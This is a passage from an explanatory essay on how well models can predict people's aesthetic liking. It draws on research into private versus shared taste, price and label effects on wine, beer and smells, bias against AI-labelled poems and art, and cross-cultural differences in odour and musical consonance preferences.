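| Other viewers' ratings of the same film | 2.06 | 0.66 |
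| Ratings of the other film | 2.46 | 0.54 |

If the correlations follow a bell curve, a d of 2.06 means that other people's weights gave a positive correlation for about 98% of the documentary's viewers, and a d of 0.66 means they did so for about 75% of the painted film's viewers. These percentages measure how reliably the predictions worked, not how accurate they were.

The visual features of the painted film *Loving Vincent* predicted a viewer's ratings fairly reliably when the weights came from her own ratings, but much less reliably when they came from other people's. This suggests that viewers responded to the features, but in different ways.

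Some weights also changed sign between the films. In *Home*, viewers preferred frames whose parts resembled one another and combined easily, but in *Loving Vincent* both weights were negative. People may look at painted images more reflectively and enjoy having something to work out. Alternatively, the measurement may have failed on painted images, because it comes from a neural network that learned from photographs of real places. Hue likewise had opposite effects for fractals and snacks in Oren and colleagues' study.

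Colour carried over from one film to the other better than any other group of features. Colourful frames got higher ratings in both films, and so did blue and green ones. Ekinci and colleagues mention a theory that people like these colours because they associate them with clear skies, water and forests. If the theory is right, blue is partly a proxy for skies and water, and adding it to a scene without them may do little to make the scene beautiful.

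### How the choice of images can reverse a result

Colourfulness doesn't always go with beauty, and any link between them may depend on which pictures the researchers collected. In *Aesthetics Without Semantics*, Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025) point out that image collections often come from photography websites, where few people post pictures they consider ugly. In one popular collection of 250,000 competition photographs, most average ratings fall between 4.5 and 6.5 out of 10.

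The researchers therefore made some ugly pictures. They started with nature photographs that contained no people, animals or man-made objects, so that viewers would have less to react to besides appearance. Forty students then used a program with sliders for colour, contrast, blur and other properties to make 872 of the pictures as ugly as they could and 919 as beautiful as they could. The researchers recorded the changes that made pictures uglier and applied them at random to another 2,951. Together with 5,684 unaltered photographs, this gave 10,426 images, each with 100 ratings from people online.

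One measure of colourfulness correlated with beauty at +0.20 among the unaltered photographs but at −0.22 across the whole collection. Both figures came from the same round of ratings, so only the choice of images can explain the difference.

The sign changed because the students had spoiled pictures both by draining the colour and by exaggerating it. Suppose that beauty is highest at a colourfulness of 5 and falls by one point for every unit above or below. Among pictures at 3, 4 and 5, the more colourful ones are more beautiful. But if garish pictures at 7, 8 and 9 are added, a straight line fitted to all six will slope downwards. The beer model had a similar problem with ethyl acetate, because brewers don't sell beers with far too much of it.

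One measure of contrast was more stable, with a correlation of about 0.5 with beauty both with and without the altered images. In the competition photographs, however, the correlation was practically zero. Parraga and colleagues think the varied subjects of those photographs, and the shortage of ugly ones, hide relationships of this kind.

The other pictures in a collection can also affect a picture's ratings. Parraga and colleagues note that people rate mediocre images higher after seeing extremely ugly ones. A model that uses only each picture's own features cannot represent this context effect.

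### How much could a perfect model of the picture predict?

Even a perfect object-only model misses private taste. The psychologist Hönekopp introduced a measure of how large that loss is, called the beholder index:

beholder index = private taste / (private taste + shared taste)

The index would be 0 if everybody had the same stable taste and 1 if people's tastes had nothing in common. It excludes noise and differences in raters' average scores, although Hönekopp proposed a second version that counts those differences as private taste.

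If noise is removed, an object-only model's best possible R² for one person's ratings is 1 minus the index. The values below come from Leder and colleagues, for women who rated by their own taste, and from Bruder and colleagues, for voices:

| What people rated | Beholder index | Best possible R² for one person's stable taste |
|---|---|---|
| Male faces | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Speech as if to an infant | 0.59 | 0.41 |
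| Lullabies | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Operatic singing | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Pop singing | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Abstract paintings | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Speech as if to an adult | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Real ratings contain noise, which lowers the ceiling further. Leder and colleagues' figures imply that a perfect object-only model would reach an R² of about 0.50 (a correlation of 0.71) on a woman's single ratings of faces, and about 0.19 (a correlation of 0.43) on her single ratings of abstract paintings. A correlation of 0.4 for abstract paintings, though low, may therefore be close to the best a model could achieve without information about the viewer. The ceiling in Iigaya and colleagues' study was probably higher, because their paintings were more varied.

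The index also depends on which objects a study uses. If all the faces are about equally attractive, people have little to agree about, and private taste seems more important than it is. Leder and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing faces and paintings that differed widely in popularity. Hönekopp's own study found that private and shared taste were about equally important for faces, whereas the index of 0.36 means that shared taste was more important.

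Photographs don't always produce much agreement either. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, collected beauty ratings for 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. In a follow-up with repeated ratings, shared taste accounted for 19% of the variation and personal taste for 58%. The index, which is personal taste's share of the two combined, was therefore about 0.75, as high as for abstract paintings.

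### Why people agree more about faces and landscapes

Researchers can also measure agreement by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everybody else's. Bruder and colleagues did this using Vessel and colleagues' published data. The correlation was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for building interiors, 0.38 for building exteriors and 0.31 for artworks. Squaring these figures gives a rough ceiling on how much of the variation an object-only model can explain, about 72% for faces and 10% for artworks.

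Vessel and colleagues think that natural things have similar importance in most people's lives, and so have similar meanings for them. Most people associate a garden with leisure and a car park with work, so they agree about which looks nicer. An abstract painting has no such shared use, so each viewer has to find her own meaning in it. Leder and colleagues add that everyone has long practice looking at faces, and that some standards of attractiveness, such as smooth skin and youth, are well known.

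They tested whether people know these standards by asking a second group of women to rate the pictures as others would. This group's average ratings had a correlation with those of the women who rated by their own taste of 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for paintings. The women were much better at predicting which faces other people find attractive than which abstract paintings other people like.

Bruder and colleagues tested Vessel's explanation on voices, with mixed results. They expected the most agreement about lullabies, which exist in many cultures, less about pop singing and the least about opera. Listeners did agree more about lullabies than about pop, but they agreed just as much about opera as about lullabies. Half of the listeners said they liked opera, so they may have learned similar ideas of what a good operatic voice sounds like. Listeners also agreed more about speech to infants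 than about speech to adults, apparently because many of them disliked the speech to infants.

Common standards could explain all of these results, whether they come from biology, everyday experience or musical training. But training doesn't always increase agreement. Specker and colleagues found no significant difference between art history students and psychology students in how much they agreed about abstract art.

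### Is private taste only noise?

People's ratings of pictures agree much better with their own ratings a week later than with other people's, which suggests that "private taste" is more than careless rating. In Leder and colleagues' study, the correlation between two women's ratings of the paintings was about 0.2, but between one woman's first and second ratings it averaged 0.71. For faces, the figures were about 0.5 and 0.80.

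The women may have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make their tastes look more stable than they were. This is less likely in the voice study, where each listener rated 330 recordings per session. The average correlation between sessions was 0.49, but it ranged from −0.13 to 0.78, so some listeners had consistent tastes and others gave ratings that were mostly noise.

If private taste is real, it should also help to predict ratings of new things, as the viewers' own weights did for *Loving Vincent*. *Cross domain consistency of aesthetic preference-driven social behavior* reports a similar result for still images. When people's ratings of artworks were predicted from their ratings of other artworks, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.55 with the actual ratings. When they were predicted from ratings of faces, the average correlation was 0.35. Shared taste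 may explain some of this accuracy, because a model based only on the artworks' popularity would also do better than chance.

In *Preserved Aesthetic Judgements in Parkinson's Disease*, the rater's identity was the best predictor of both liking and beauty ratings, ahead of every measured property of the artworks. This is limited evidence for private taste, since a model can use a person's identity just to learn that she rates everything highly.

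People's private tastes can differ even when the context is the same. The women in Leder and colleagues' study saw the same pictures for the same length of time and answered the same question, but their tastes in abstract paintings differed greatly.

Private taste therefore belongs to the person term in f(object, context, person). It may have come from earlier circumstances, as when a painting appeals to someone because it reminds her of the house where she grew up. But she may like the painting just as much in a gallery as in a laboratory, with or without a price tag. Predicting whether she will like it requires more information about her, such as her ratings of other paintings or an interview, and a record of where she saw this one may not help.

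An object-only model can thus have a low R² even when context has no effect, so a low R² is not evidence that context matters. With abstract paintings, even a perfect object-only model would miss about three quarters of the variation in a person's stable taste. To test whether context matters, researchers have to change the context while the same people, or similar groups, judge the same object.

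## How much does expectation change liking when the object stays the same?

Two glasses of wine from the same bottle have the same features, so a model of the form f(object) must predict the same liking for both. If people enjoy one glass more because they saw a higher price beside it, more chemical measurements cannot correct the prediction. Experiments that keep the object the same avoid the main difficulty with the beer reviews, where price, reputation and chemistry all varied together.

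### One wine at three prices

Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, gave 30 people sips of three wines while scanning their brains. All three wines sold for €12 a bottle, but before each sip a screen showed a price of €3, €6 or €18. Each wine appeared equally often at each price, and each person rated the pleasantness of 108 sips on a nine-point scale.

The average rating was 4.19 when the stated price was €3 and 5.21 when it was €18. A model given information only about the wine could at best predict about 4.7 for both, which is about half a point from the average at each price. On half of the trials, people also had to pay a tenth of the stated price out of money they had earned earlier, but this made no significant difference to their ratings.

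Whether one point is a lot depends on how much the ratings varied for other reasons. Schmidt and colleagues put their predictors on a common scale, so squaring a predictor's coefficient gives roughly the variance in ratings that goes with it:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Stated price | 0.20 | 5% |
| Which wine it was | 0.006 | 0.2% |
| Differences between people's average ratings | 0.92 | 22% |
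| Everything else | 3.07 | 73% |

The stated price mattered about 30 times as much as the wine, partly because the researchers chose three wines of the same price and numbered them 1 to 3 in their analysis as if they lay on a scale, which can hide differences. The stated price still accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings. Most of the rest was variation within each person's ratings that neither the wine nor the price explained, which isn't surprising when a sip is 1.25 ml, about a quarter of a teaspoon.

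### Does a high price help, or does a low price hurt?

A week later the same people tasted the wines without prices and gave them an average rating of 5.03. Compared with this baseline, the €3 label lowered ratings by 0.83 and the €18 label raised them by only 0.18, so most of the effect seems to come from the low price. But the baseline is weak, because the blind sips were four times as large and people rated how much they liked the wine instead of how pleasant it was.

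The choice of prices may also explain the asymmetry. €3 is a quarter of the real price of €12, whereas €18 is only one and a half times the real price. If blind tasters treat the wine as costing €12 and each doubling of the price adds the same amount to liking, a loss of 0.83 over two halvings implies a gain of about 0.24 at €18, close to the observed 0.18. On these assumptions, people could be equally sensitive to low and high prices.

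Two later experiments point in opposite directions. In *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021) had 140 visitors to a public event in Basel each taste six small glasses of wine. Some visitors saw a 10-franc wine labelled as 40 francs, or a 65-franc wine labelled as 16, while others saw the true prices. In *Half-Blind Tasting*, Goldstein (2020) poured 53 people at Berkeley two glasses from identical bottles. One bottle had its label and true price on view, and the other was in a paper bag. He asked which wine they preferred and what they would pay for each.

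| Experiment and measure | Effect of a low price | Effect of a high price |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues, 9-point scale, against blind tasting | −0.83 | +0.18 |
| Werner and colleagues, 6-point scale, against the true price | −0.24 | +0.51 |
| Goldstein, share choosing the visible bottle, against 50% | −24 points | +9 points |
| Goldstein, willingness to pay, against the bagged bottle | −$2.19 | +$4.78 |

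Werner and colleagues found a significant effect of raising the price but not of lowering it. However, only about 70 people tasted each version of each wine, so either effect could easily be off by a quarter of a point, and chance could easily explain the difference between 0.51 and 0.24. In Goldstein's study, the choices suggest that a low price matters more than a high one, but the dollar figures suggest the opposite, and only 18 people tasted the $50 wine. The visible bottles also had their labels on, so price may not explain the whole effect.

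Almenberg and Dreber (2011), in *When Does the Price Affect the Taste?*, found that disclosing a high price before tasting raised ratings considerably, but only among women, and that disclosing a low price did not lower ratings. Together, these experiments give good evidence that price changes liking, but they don't establish whether high or low prices have the larger effect.

In an influential experiment reported in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2008), twenty people tasted three wines but believed there were five. Two of the wines were each presented at two prices. One of these, which really cost $90, was presented at both $90 and $10. People enjoyed it more at the higher price, although in a blind tasting, how much they liked the wines wasn't correlated with the real prices.

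Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, told Caltech why a brain might work this way. If someone has good reason to expect a wine to be pleasant, it makes sense to combine that information with what she tastes, and most people believe that more expensive wines are better. That belief may not help an ordinary drinker much. In an earlier blind tasting of 523 wines, described by Werner and colleagues, experts enjoyed the more expensive wines more, while everyone else enjoyed them slightly less.

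### Does the wine taste better, or do people only say so?

People may rate expensive wine higher without enjoying it more. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* raises the possibility that people do this to seem like someone who prefers expensive things. If so, the experiments measure what people are willing to report, and a model trained on the ratings would learn how people want to be seen as well as what they enjoy.

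Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try It, You'll Like It*, separated the two explanations by varying when people learned what was in a beer. They asked pub customers to compare ordinary beer with "MIT brew", the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group was never told about the vinegar, another was told before tasting, and a third was told after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred. Significantly fewer people preferred the MIT brew in the group told before tasting than in the group never told. Telling people after they tasted it made no significant difference.

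Both informed groups knew about the vinegar when they answered. If knowing about it had only made people reluctant to admit that they liked the beer, it should have done so in both groups. The timing suggests that the information changed how the beer tasted. But people who have just decided that they like a beer may also be reluctant to change their answer, so information given after tasting would have little effect even if information given beforehand did not change the taste.

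Williams re-examined this kind of experiment in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception* and asked how the change happens. Expectation might alter how the senses and the brain interpret the beer, or only what the drinker pays attention to. For example, a drinker who knows about the vinegar may search for a sourness she would otherwise have missed. The distinction matters little for predicting her enjoyment, since she enjoys the beer less in both cases.

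Using brain scans, Plassmann and colleagues found more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area that tracks pleasantness, when people believed a wine was expensive. Schmidt and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum and parts of the prefrontal cortex statistically accounted for some of the price's effect on ratings, although none of these results survived the strictest correction for searching the whole brain.

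However, a difference in activity in the brain's reward areas doesn't always come with a difference in liking. Rramani, Barakat and colleagues (2022), in *Nutrition claims influence expectations about food attributes*, scanned 39 people who drank milk drinks with and without the claim "protein-rich". Activity in a region that includes part of the ventral striatum was lower with the claim, but people rated the drinks as equally pleasant. The timing of the vinegar's disclosure is therefore better evidence that the experience changed than the scans are.

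### Names, brands and ingredients

A name can change liking more directly than a price, because it tells people what they are smelling or tasting. In *The Influence of Verbal Labeling on the Perception of Odors*, Herz and von Clef (2001) presented the same smells with a pleasant name in one session and an unpleasant one in another. People liked one of the smells, a mixture of acids, much better when it was called "parmesan cheese" than when it was called "vomit". In *Cognitive Modulation of Olfactory Processing*, de Araujo, Rolls and colleagues (2005) found a similar result with a cheesy smell labelled "cheddar cheese" or "body odor".

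Both names are plausible because cheese shares some of its smell with vomit and sweat. A chemical analysis could identify the acids exactly without showing whether the person smelling them thinks of food or illness. Taste works similarly. Rramani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated the pleasantness of one savoury solution differently depending on whether it was labelled "rich and delicious taste", "monosodium glutamate" or "boiled vegetable water".

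Brands affect liking too. Kühn and Gallinat (2013), in *Does Taste Matter?*, told 15 people that they would taste four colas: Coca-Cola, Pepsi, a supermarket brand called River Cola, and a test drink from a food laboratory. Every sip was the same mixture of the first three. People liked it significantly more when a picture identified it as Coca-Cola or Pepsi than when a picture identified it as either of the others. In interviews afterwards, nobody thought the drinks were indistinguishable, and some people expressed strong preferences between them. Nobody tasted the mixture without a brand, so we can't tell how much the famous names raised liking and how much the obscure ones lowered it.

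Not every label changes liking. In *Music Influences Hedonic and Taste Ratings in Beer* (2016), Reinoso Carvalho, Velasco and colleagues served the same dark beer to 231 visitors at a Brussels brewery. One group saw a plain bottle, another saw the labelled bottle and learned that a rock band had helped create the beer, and a third also heard one of the band's songs. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they liked the beer.

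However, the listeners rated the whole experience of drinking with music 5.53 out of 7, compared with 4.91 for the beer. They could apparently enjoy the occasion more without attributing the extra pleasure to the drink. A dataset with a single "liking" column would lose this distinction, and its ratings would depend on whether people thought they were rating the beer or the whole experience.

The effect of expectation can also depend on which part of the experience people rate. In an Italian experiment, *Information Drives Sensory Perception and Willingness-to-Pay for Partially Dealcoholized Wine*, people who read about a wine's production and nutritional content rated its look, smell and overall quality higher than people who did not, but not its taste. The two groups also differed in their wine-drinking habits, so the information may not explain the whole difference in ratings.

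### When the label promises the wrong thing

Psychologists call it assimilation when liking moves towards what a person expected, and contrast when it moves away. A common theory holds that small mismatches produce assimilation, because people hardly notice them, and that large ones produce contrast. *Hedonic contrast under misleading labels* (Vanek, Zhuang and Larsen, 2026) describes an experiment in which people found a bitter breath freshener more unpleasant after hearing that it was Japanese candy, and enjoyed a fruit drink more when they had expected cough syrup.

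A simple equation covers both cases:

liking = taste + w × (expectation − taste)

Here "taste" stands for how much the person would have liked the food without any expectation. Suppose taste is 3 on a nine-point scale and the label leads her to expect a 7. If w is 0.2, she will rate the food 3.8, which is assimilation. If w is −0.1, she will rate it 2.6, which is contrast. If w is 0, she will rate it 3, because the label doesn't affect how much she likes it. According to the theory, w is positive when the gap between expectation and taste is small and negative when it is large.

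w is easy to estimate when researchers record expected liking as well as liking after tasting. It is the difference in ratings after tasting between two labels, divided by the difference in expected ratings. Most of the wine experiments didn't measure expected liking, so w can't be calculated from their results.

Vanek and colleagues measured this by giving 40 Mandarin speakers in Auckland ten odd foods, including tuna yoghurt and honey noodles, under labels that were accurate, misleading or uninformative. Misleading labels described the opposite kind of flavour, so the tuna yoghurt was labelled "strawberry yoghurt". People rated each food from its label alone and then again after tasting a teaspoonful. The same people also tried smoked salmon ice cream, a food from an earlier study, labelled either "ice-cream" or "savoury mousse".

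| Food | Change in expected liking from the misleading label | Change in liking after tasting | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoury foods with sweet labels | +3.28 | −0.44 | −0.13 |
| Sweet foods with savoury labels | +1.52 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Salmon ice cream called "ice-cream" | +2.77 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

Vanek and colleagues describe their results as robust contrast effects because pleasantness fell much further after tasting when a sweet label had misled people. For savoury foods it dropped from 6.71 to 2.51, compared with a drop from 3.43 to 2.95 under accurate labels. But most of that difference comes from the higher starting point. Contrast in the equation's sense requires the misled tasters to end up liking the food less than the others did. Their final ratings were a little lower in all three rows, but the differences among the ten foods weren't significant and the one for the salmon ice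 cream is tiny. People who expected strawberry disliked the tuna yoghurt about as much as people who knew what it was.

Before their scanner study, Rramani and colleagues gave 110 people chocolate milk drinks with and without the claim "fat-reduced" or "protein-rich", both of which were true of all the drinks. The fat claim lowered expected pleasantness by about 0.9 points out of 9, and the protein claim by about 1.2. After tasting, the average difference between drinks with and without a claim was less than 0.1 points, and a statistical test ruled out anything larger than a small effect.

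The claims still affected other judgments after tasting. People rated the drinks as healthier when they carried a claim, and as less filling when the claim was "fat-reduced". This fits Rangel's explanation. People can learn a lot from a mouthful of chocolate milk about whether it is pleasant but almost nothing about whether it is healthy, so they have more reason to rely on the label when judging healthiness. This may also help explain why prices had a clear effect in Bonn, where people judged very similar wines from a quarter of a teaspoon, while the milk drinkers had up to 100 ml at a time. None of these experiments tested this by varying the size of the sip.

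### Poems and pictures labelled as made by AI

A label can also affect how much people like something they don't taste or smell, such as a poem. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable From Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery asked people to rate poems by well-known poets and by ChatGPT. They told some readers that a computer had written the poems, told others that a person had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Readers who believed the poems were by AI gave them lower ratings, regardless of who had written them. Overall, though, the ChatGPT poems received higher ratings than those by the well-known poets.

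A model given only the words of the poems would have the same input in all three groups. If it were trained on the ratings of uninformed readers, it might correctly learn that people enjoy the simpler style of the ChatGPT poems, but then overestimate how much they would enjoy the same poems in a book with ChatGPT's name on the cover.

In *Bias Against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) found a similar penalty for pictures. People valued the same image less when it was labeled as AI-made.

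The explanation may differ from the one for wine, because a drinker can use the price to guess at the flavour, while a reader has the whole poem in front of her. She may read it less generously because she expects a computer to write badly, in which case the label works much like a low price. Or she may care who wrote it. A poem about grief can move her partly because she thinks somebody grieved, and better wording would not replace that. Showing that these effects occur does not settle whether a fair estimate of her preferences should include them.

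### Expectations that a computer can calculate

Prices and labels come from outside the object, but music also creates expectations as it plays. Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure*, used a statistical model to calculate them for 80,000 chords in American pop songs. The model learned which chords tend to follow which, and then assigned a probability p to every chord that could come next. Two quantities follow from these probabilities:

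surprise of a chord = −log₂ p(chord)

uncertainty before the chord = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over all the chords that could come next

Surprise is high when an improbable chord arrives. The model calculates uncertainty before the chord arrives, by averaging the surprise of each possible chord, weighted by its probability. Uncertainty is therefore high when many chords are about equally likely. Suppose that after a familiar sequence one chord has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1. The uncertainty is low, at 0.47 bits. The likely chord has a surprise of 0.15 bits and the unlikely one 3.3 bits. If eight chords were equally likely instead, the uncertainty would be 3 bits, and so would the surprise of whichever chord arrived.

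Cheung and colleagues removed the melody and words from some of the songs so that listeners would respond to the chords rather than to a hit they recognised. Listeners rated their pleasure as the chords played. They enjoyed surprising chords when they had been fairly sure what would come next, but preferred chords that weren't very surprising when they had been unsure. A model of musical pleasure therefore needs a term that combines surprise with uncertainty.

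Measuring only a chord's notes would miss all this, because the same C major chord can be obvious at the end of one phrase and startling in the middle of another. A recording of the song supplies the preceding chords, but the probabilities also depend on the music the model learned from. Cheung and colleagues trained the model on American chart hits, a reasonable stand-in for the listening history of someone who grew up with Western pop. The same chord may be more or less surprising to a listener who grew up with different music.

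## How far do learned predictors of liking carry from one culture to another?

A predictor of liking may fail when it is applied to people who grew up with different things from the people who supplied its ratings. For example, a model trained only on chords from American hits may fail for listeners who grew up with other music. Predictors of how pleasant a smell is have transferred best between cultures, probably because pleasantness depends a good deal on the chemistry of the molecules.

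### A machine that predicts which smells people like

In *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose*, Haddad, Medhanie and colleagues (2010) measured 76 odorants with a device whose 16 chemical sensors each respond to many substances. They asked Israelis to rate how pleasant each odorant was, then trained a small neural network to predict the median rating from 120 properties of the sensor signals.

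The test used 22 essential oils that the network had not learned from. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the median ratings of 14 Israelis. Individual Israelis' ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the same median, so the network did nearly as well as a single rater.

The researchers then gave the oils to recent immigrants from rural Ethiopia, who had been in Israel for about two years and still lived as a community. Without retraining, the device's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the Ethiopians' median ratings, while a typical Ethiopian's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with those medians. Haddad and colleagues conclude that the device works equally well in both cultures because 0.52 doesn't differ significantly from the 0.64 found for the first group. This is weak evidence of equality, since with only 22 oils the correlation could have fallen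 to about 0.25 without the difference being significant. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.75 but differed significantly on 7 of the 22 oils.

The claim also applies only to smells in jars. Haddad and colleagues expect that the two groups would have disagreed more if they had smelled the same oils in food. They point out that nobody in France makes cheese perfume, and suggest that the French treat the smell of their cheese as a sign of good cheese rather than finding it pleasant in itself.

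In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) asked 225 people in nine non-Western communities, from rainforest hunter-gatherers to city dwellers in Thailand and Mexico, to arrange ten scented pens from most to least pleasant. Each pen contained a single kind of molecule. The molecule accounted for 41% of the variation in ranks, culture for 6%, and individual differences, which include both personal taste and noise, for 54%. When the researchers randomly shuffled people between cultures, culture still accounted for 2%, so its real share may be nearer 4%.

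The researchers also tested a predictor trained on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules. In every culture, its ranking was closer to the group's average ranking than a typical member's was. A perfect model of this kind could account for 41% of the variation in individual ranks, and adding each person's culture would raise this only to about 47%. As with faces, the amount of agreement depends on which objects are chosen, and the researchers had picked ten molecules whose ratings by New Yorkers ranged from unpleasant to pleasant.

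### The right order at the wrong level

Ranking hides any difference in how much people like the smells overall. Someone who loves all ten smells and someone who hates all ten must both use the ranks 1 to 10. Arshamian and colleagues had a good reason to use ranks, since some of the communities don't use numbers or rating scales, but their 6% can include only differences in the order of the smells.

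Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?*, used ratings. They had 582 people rate 15 smells, including coffee, onion, leather and peach. The participants were Poles, Malaysians, Hadza hunter-gatherers from Tanzania, Tsimane' from the Bolivian Amazon and Yali from the highlands of New Guinea. Population accounted for 7% of the variation, which looks like the same result as Arshamian and colleagues' 6%. But this 7% measures how much each population liked the smells overall, which ranks can't show. A model that also let each population have its own order accounted for 28% in total, and subtraction gives the rest of the comparison:

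| Source of variation | Arshamian and colleagues | Sorokowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which smell it was | 41% | 14% |
| Each culture's overall level | not measurable | 7% |
| Each culture's own order | 6% | about 7% |
| Everything else | 54% | about 72% |

In the second study, culture therefore mattered about as much as the smell did. Most of the smells were of foods and plants, which people in different places eat and use differently, whereas Arshamian and colleagues used isolated molecules. The Tsimane' liked leather but disliked coffee, and the Yali liked onion much more than the other groups did. Overall, the Yali's preferences did not correlate significantly with those of any other group.

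The newest study, *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (2026), found the same mixture of agreement and disagreement. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues tested 394 Hadza, Pakistanis, Scots and Dani (another people of highland New Guinea), aged 3 to 81, on 11 smells. The rank correlation between pairs of cultures averaged 0.79. Fish ranked last in all four cultures, but on a scale from 0 to 100 it averaged 48.5 among the Hadza and 13.95 among Pakistanis.

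The two groups used different rating scales, but this can't account for the whole gap between them. The Hadza chose between "I don't like it", "not sure" and "I like it", which the researchers scored as 0, 50 and 100, while the others had five options. The Hadza ratings of fish had a standard deviation of 47.9, close to the largest possible. With three options, that spread and an average of 48.5 imply that about 45% liked the smell, 47% disliked it and 8% were unsure. Even if, on the five-point scale, everyone who liked it had chosen the milder "I like it" (75) and everyone who disliked it had chosen the strongest dislike (0), the Hadza average would still be about 37.

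The calculation also shows that very few of the Hadza felt neutral about fish, so the figure of 48.5 is a poor guide to almost any of them. Kowal and colleagues suggest that some of them lived closer to Lake Eyasi and ate more fish, although nobody recorded their diets. If so, a model would need more than the fact that someone was Hadza to predict how much they liked fish.

Familiarity accounted for 13.5% of the variation in this study and 37% in the one by Sorokowski and colleagues, where it was the strongest predictor. In the earlier study, adjusting for familiarity raised the Hadza's average level from 28.8 to 39.6, almost the same as the Malaysians'. Both percentages may exaggerate how much familiarity causes liking, because people may be readier to say they know a smell when they enjoy it. Kowal and colleagues did not tell participants what the smells were. Since a name alone can change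 how much people like a smell, part of the difference between cultures may come from what participants guessed the smells were.

Kowal and colleagues expected young children to agree more than adults, because adults have had decades to absorb their culture's tastes, but they found no clear sign of this. They think children may learn these tastes very early, perhaps even before birth, from what their mothers eat.

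Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception*, compared 909 people in 16 regions, nearly all tested in cities such as Cairo, Tokyo and Buenos Aires. Each person rated smells on 12 qualities, including pleasantness, intensity and edibility. For each quality, the researchers calculated how far a person's ratings were, on average, from everyone else's. This average reflects how high or low the person's ratings were overall, not how they ranked the smells. Region accounted for 9.6% of the variation in these averages across all 12 qualities together, 8% for pleasantness alone and 17% for intensity. Some of this may reflect regional differences in how people use rating scales. People within a single city also disagree about intensity. *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population* (2012) reports a typical correlation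 between two raters of 0.36 for intensity and 0.68 for pleasantness.

Like the imaginary beer model whose predictions were all two points too high, a predictor of smells can get the order right and the level wrong. If the spread of a set of scores is its standard deviation, then

mean squared error = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)² + 2 × spread₁ × spread₂ × (1 − correlation)

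A correlation depends only on the last term. Suppose a model reproduces exactly how much Poles like each smell, and someone uses it to predict the Hadza's average ratings. In Sorokowski and colleagues' data, the two groups' overall averages were 54.8 and 28.8. If the spread across smells is 15 points in both groups and the correlation is 0.79, the error is

26² + 0² + 2 × 15 × 15 × 0.21 = 676 + 0 + 94.5 = 770.5

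The variance of the Hadza scores is 15², or 225, so R² is 1 − 770.5/225, or about −2.4. Without the difference in level, it would be 1 − 94.5/225, or 0.58.

A few ratings from the new group are enough to estimate the 26-point difference in level and correct for it. The same correction would not help with the Yali, who ranked the smells differently.

### Consonance in Boston and in the Amazon

Cultures can also differ in whether a feature matters at all. A weighted sum like the one for paintings would then need different weights in each culture, and correcting its overall level would not help.

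Musical harmony is the best-studied example. Western listeners call a combination of notes consonant if it sounds pleasant, and their frequencies usually form simple ratios, such as 2:1 for an octave or 3:2 for a perfect fifth. Many scientists assumed that everyone enjoys these combinations for biological reasons. McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, tested this with the Tsimane', whose own music has no harmony. They played chords to 64 Tsimane' in a village without electricity or a road, to residents of a Bolivian town and of the capital, and to Americans with and without musical experience.

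The Americans strongly preferred consonant chords, and the Bolivians from the town and the capital preferred them less strongly. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. In a second study, the researchers recorded Tsimane' songs and layered them to make harmonies. American musicians preferred the consonant versions of this unfamiliar music, but a new group of 50 Tsimane' did not.

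A bad test can produce a result of "no preference", so the researchers checked several other explanations. The Tsimane' preferred recordings of laughter to recordings of gasps, which suggests they understood the task. They also preferred smooth tones to rough ones, in which two close frequencies produce rapid beating, so they could have preferences about unfamiliar sounds. They could often tell when some of the frequencies in a tone were out of tune with the others, although less reliably than the Americans.

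In *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations of musical intervals*, McPherson, Dolan and colleagues (2020) played two notes at once to Bostonians and Tsimane' and asked whether they heard one sound or two. Both groups more often mistook consonant pairs for a single sound, but only the Bostonians found those pairs more pleasant. Measuring how a chord sounds to a Tsimane' listener would therefore not show whether she likes it.

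A predictor trained on ratings from Boston would give a large weight to simple ratios and predict differences in liking that don't exist among the Tsimane'. It would also miss the effect of the distance in pitch between notes. In McDermott and colleagues' second study, the Tsimane' gave higher ratings to notes that were further apart, with a correlation of 0.94 for synthetic notes, while the Americans' ratings had almost no relation to this distance.

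If exposure to Western music creates a preference for consonance, Tsimane' with more contact with the outside world should have a stronger one. McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction with 107 villagers in *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*. They scored the villagers on 16 questions about topics such as trips to town, schooling, mobile phones and hymns, then divided them at the median score. The more integrated half had a small but significant preference for consonance, and the less integrated half had none. The preference was larger among residents of a Bolivian town, larger still in a Bolivian city, and largest in Boston. Other preferences measured with the same task didn't vary between groups, so the more integrated villagers weren't just readier to give definite answers.

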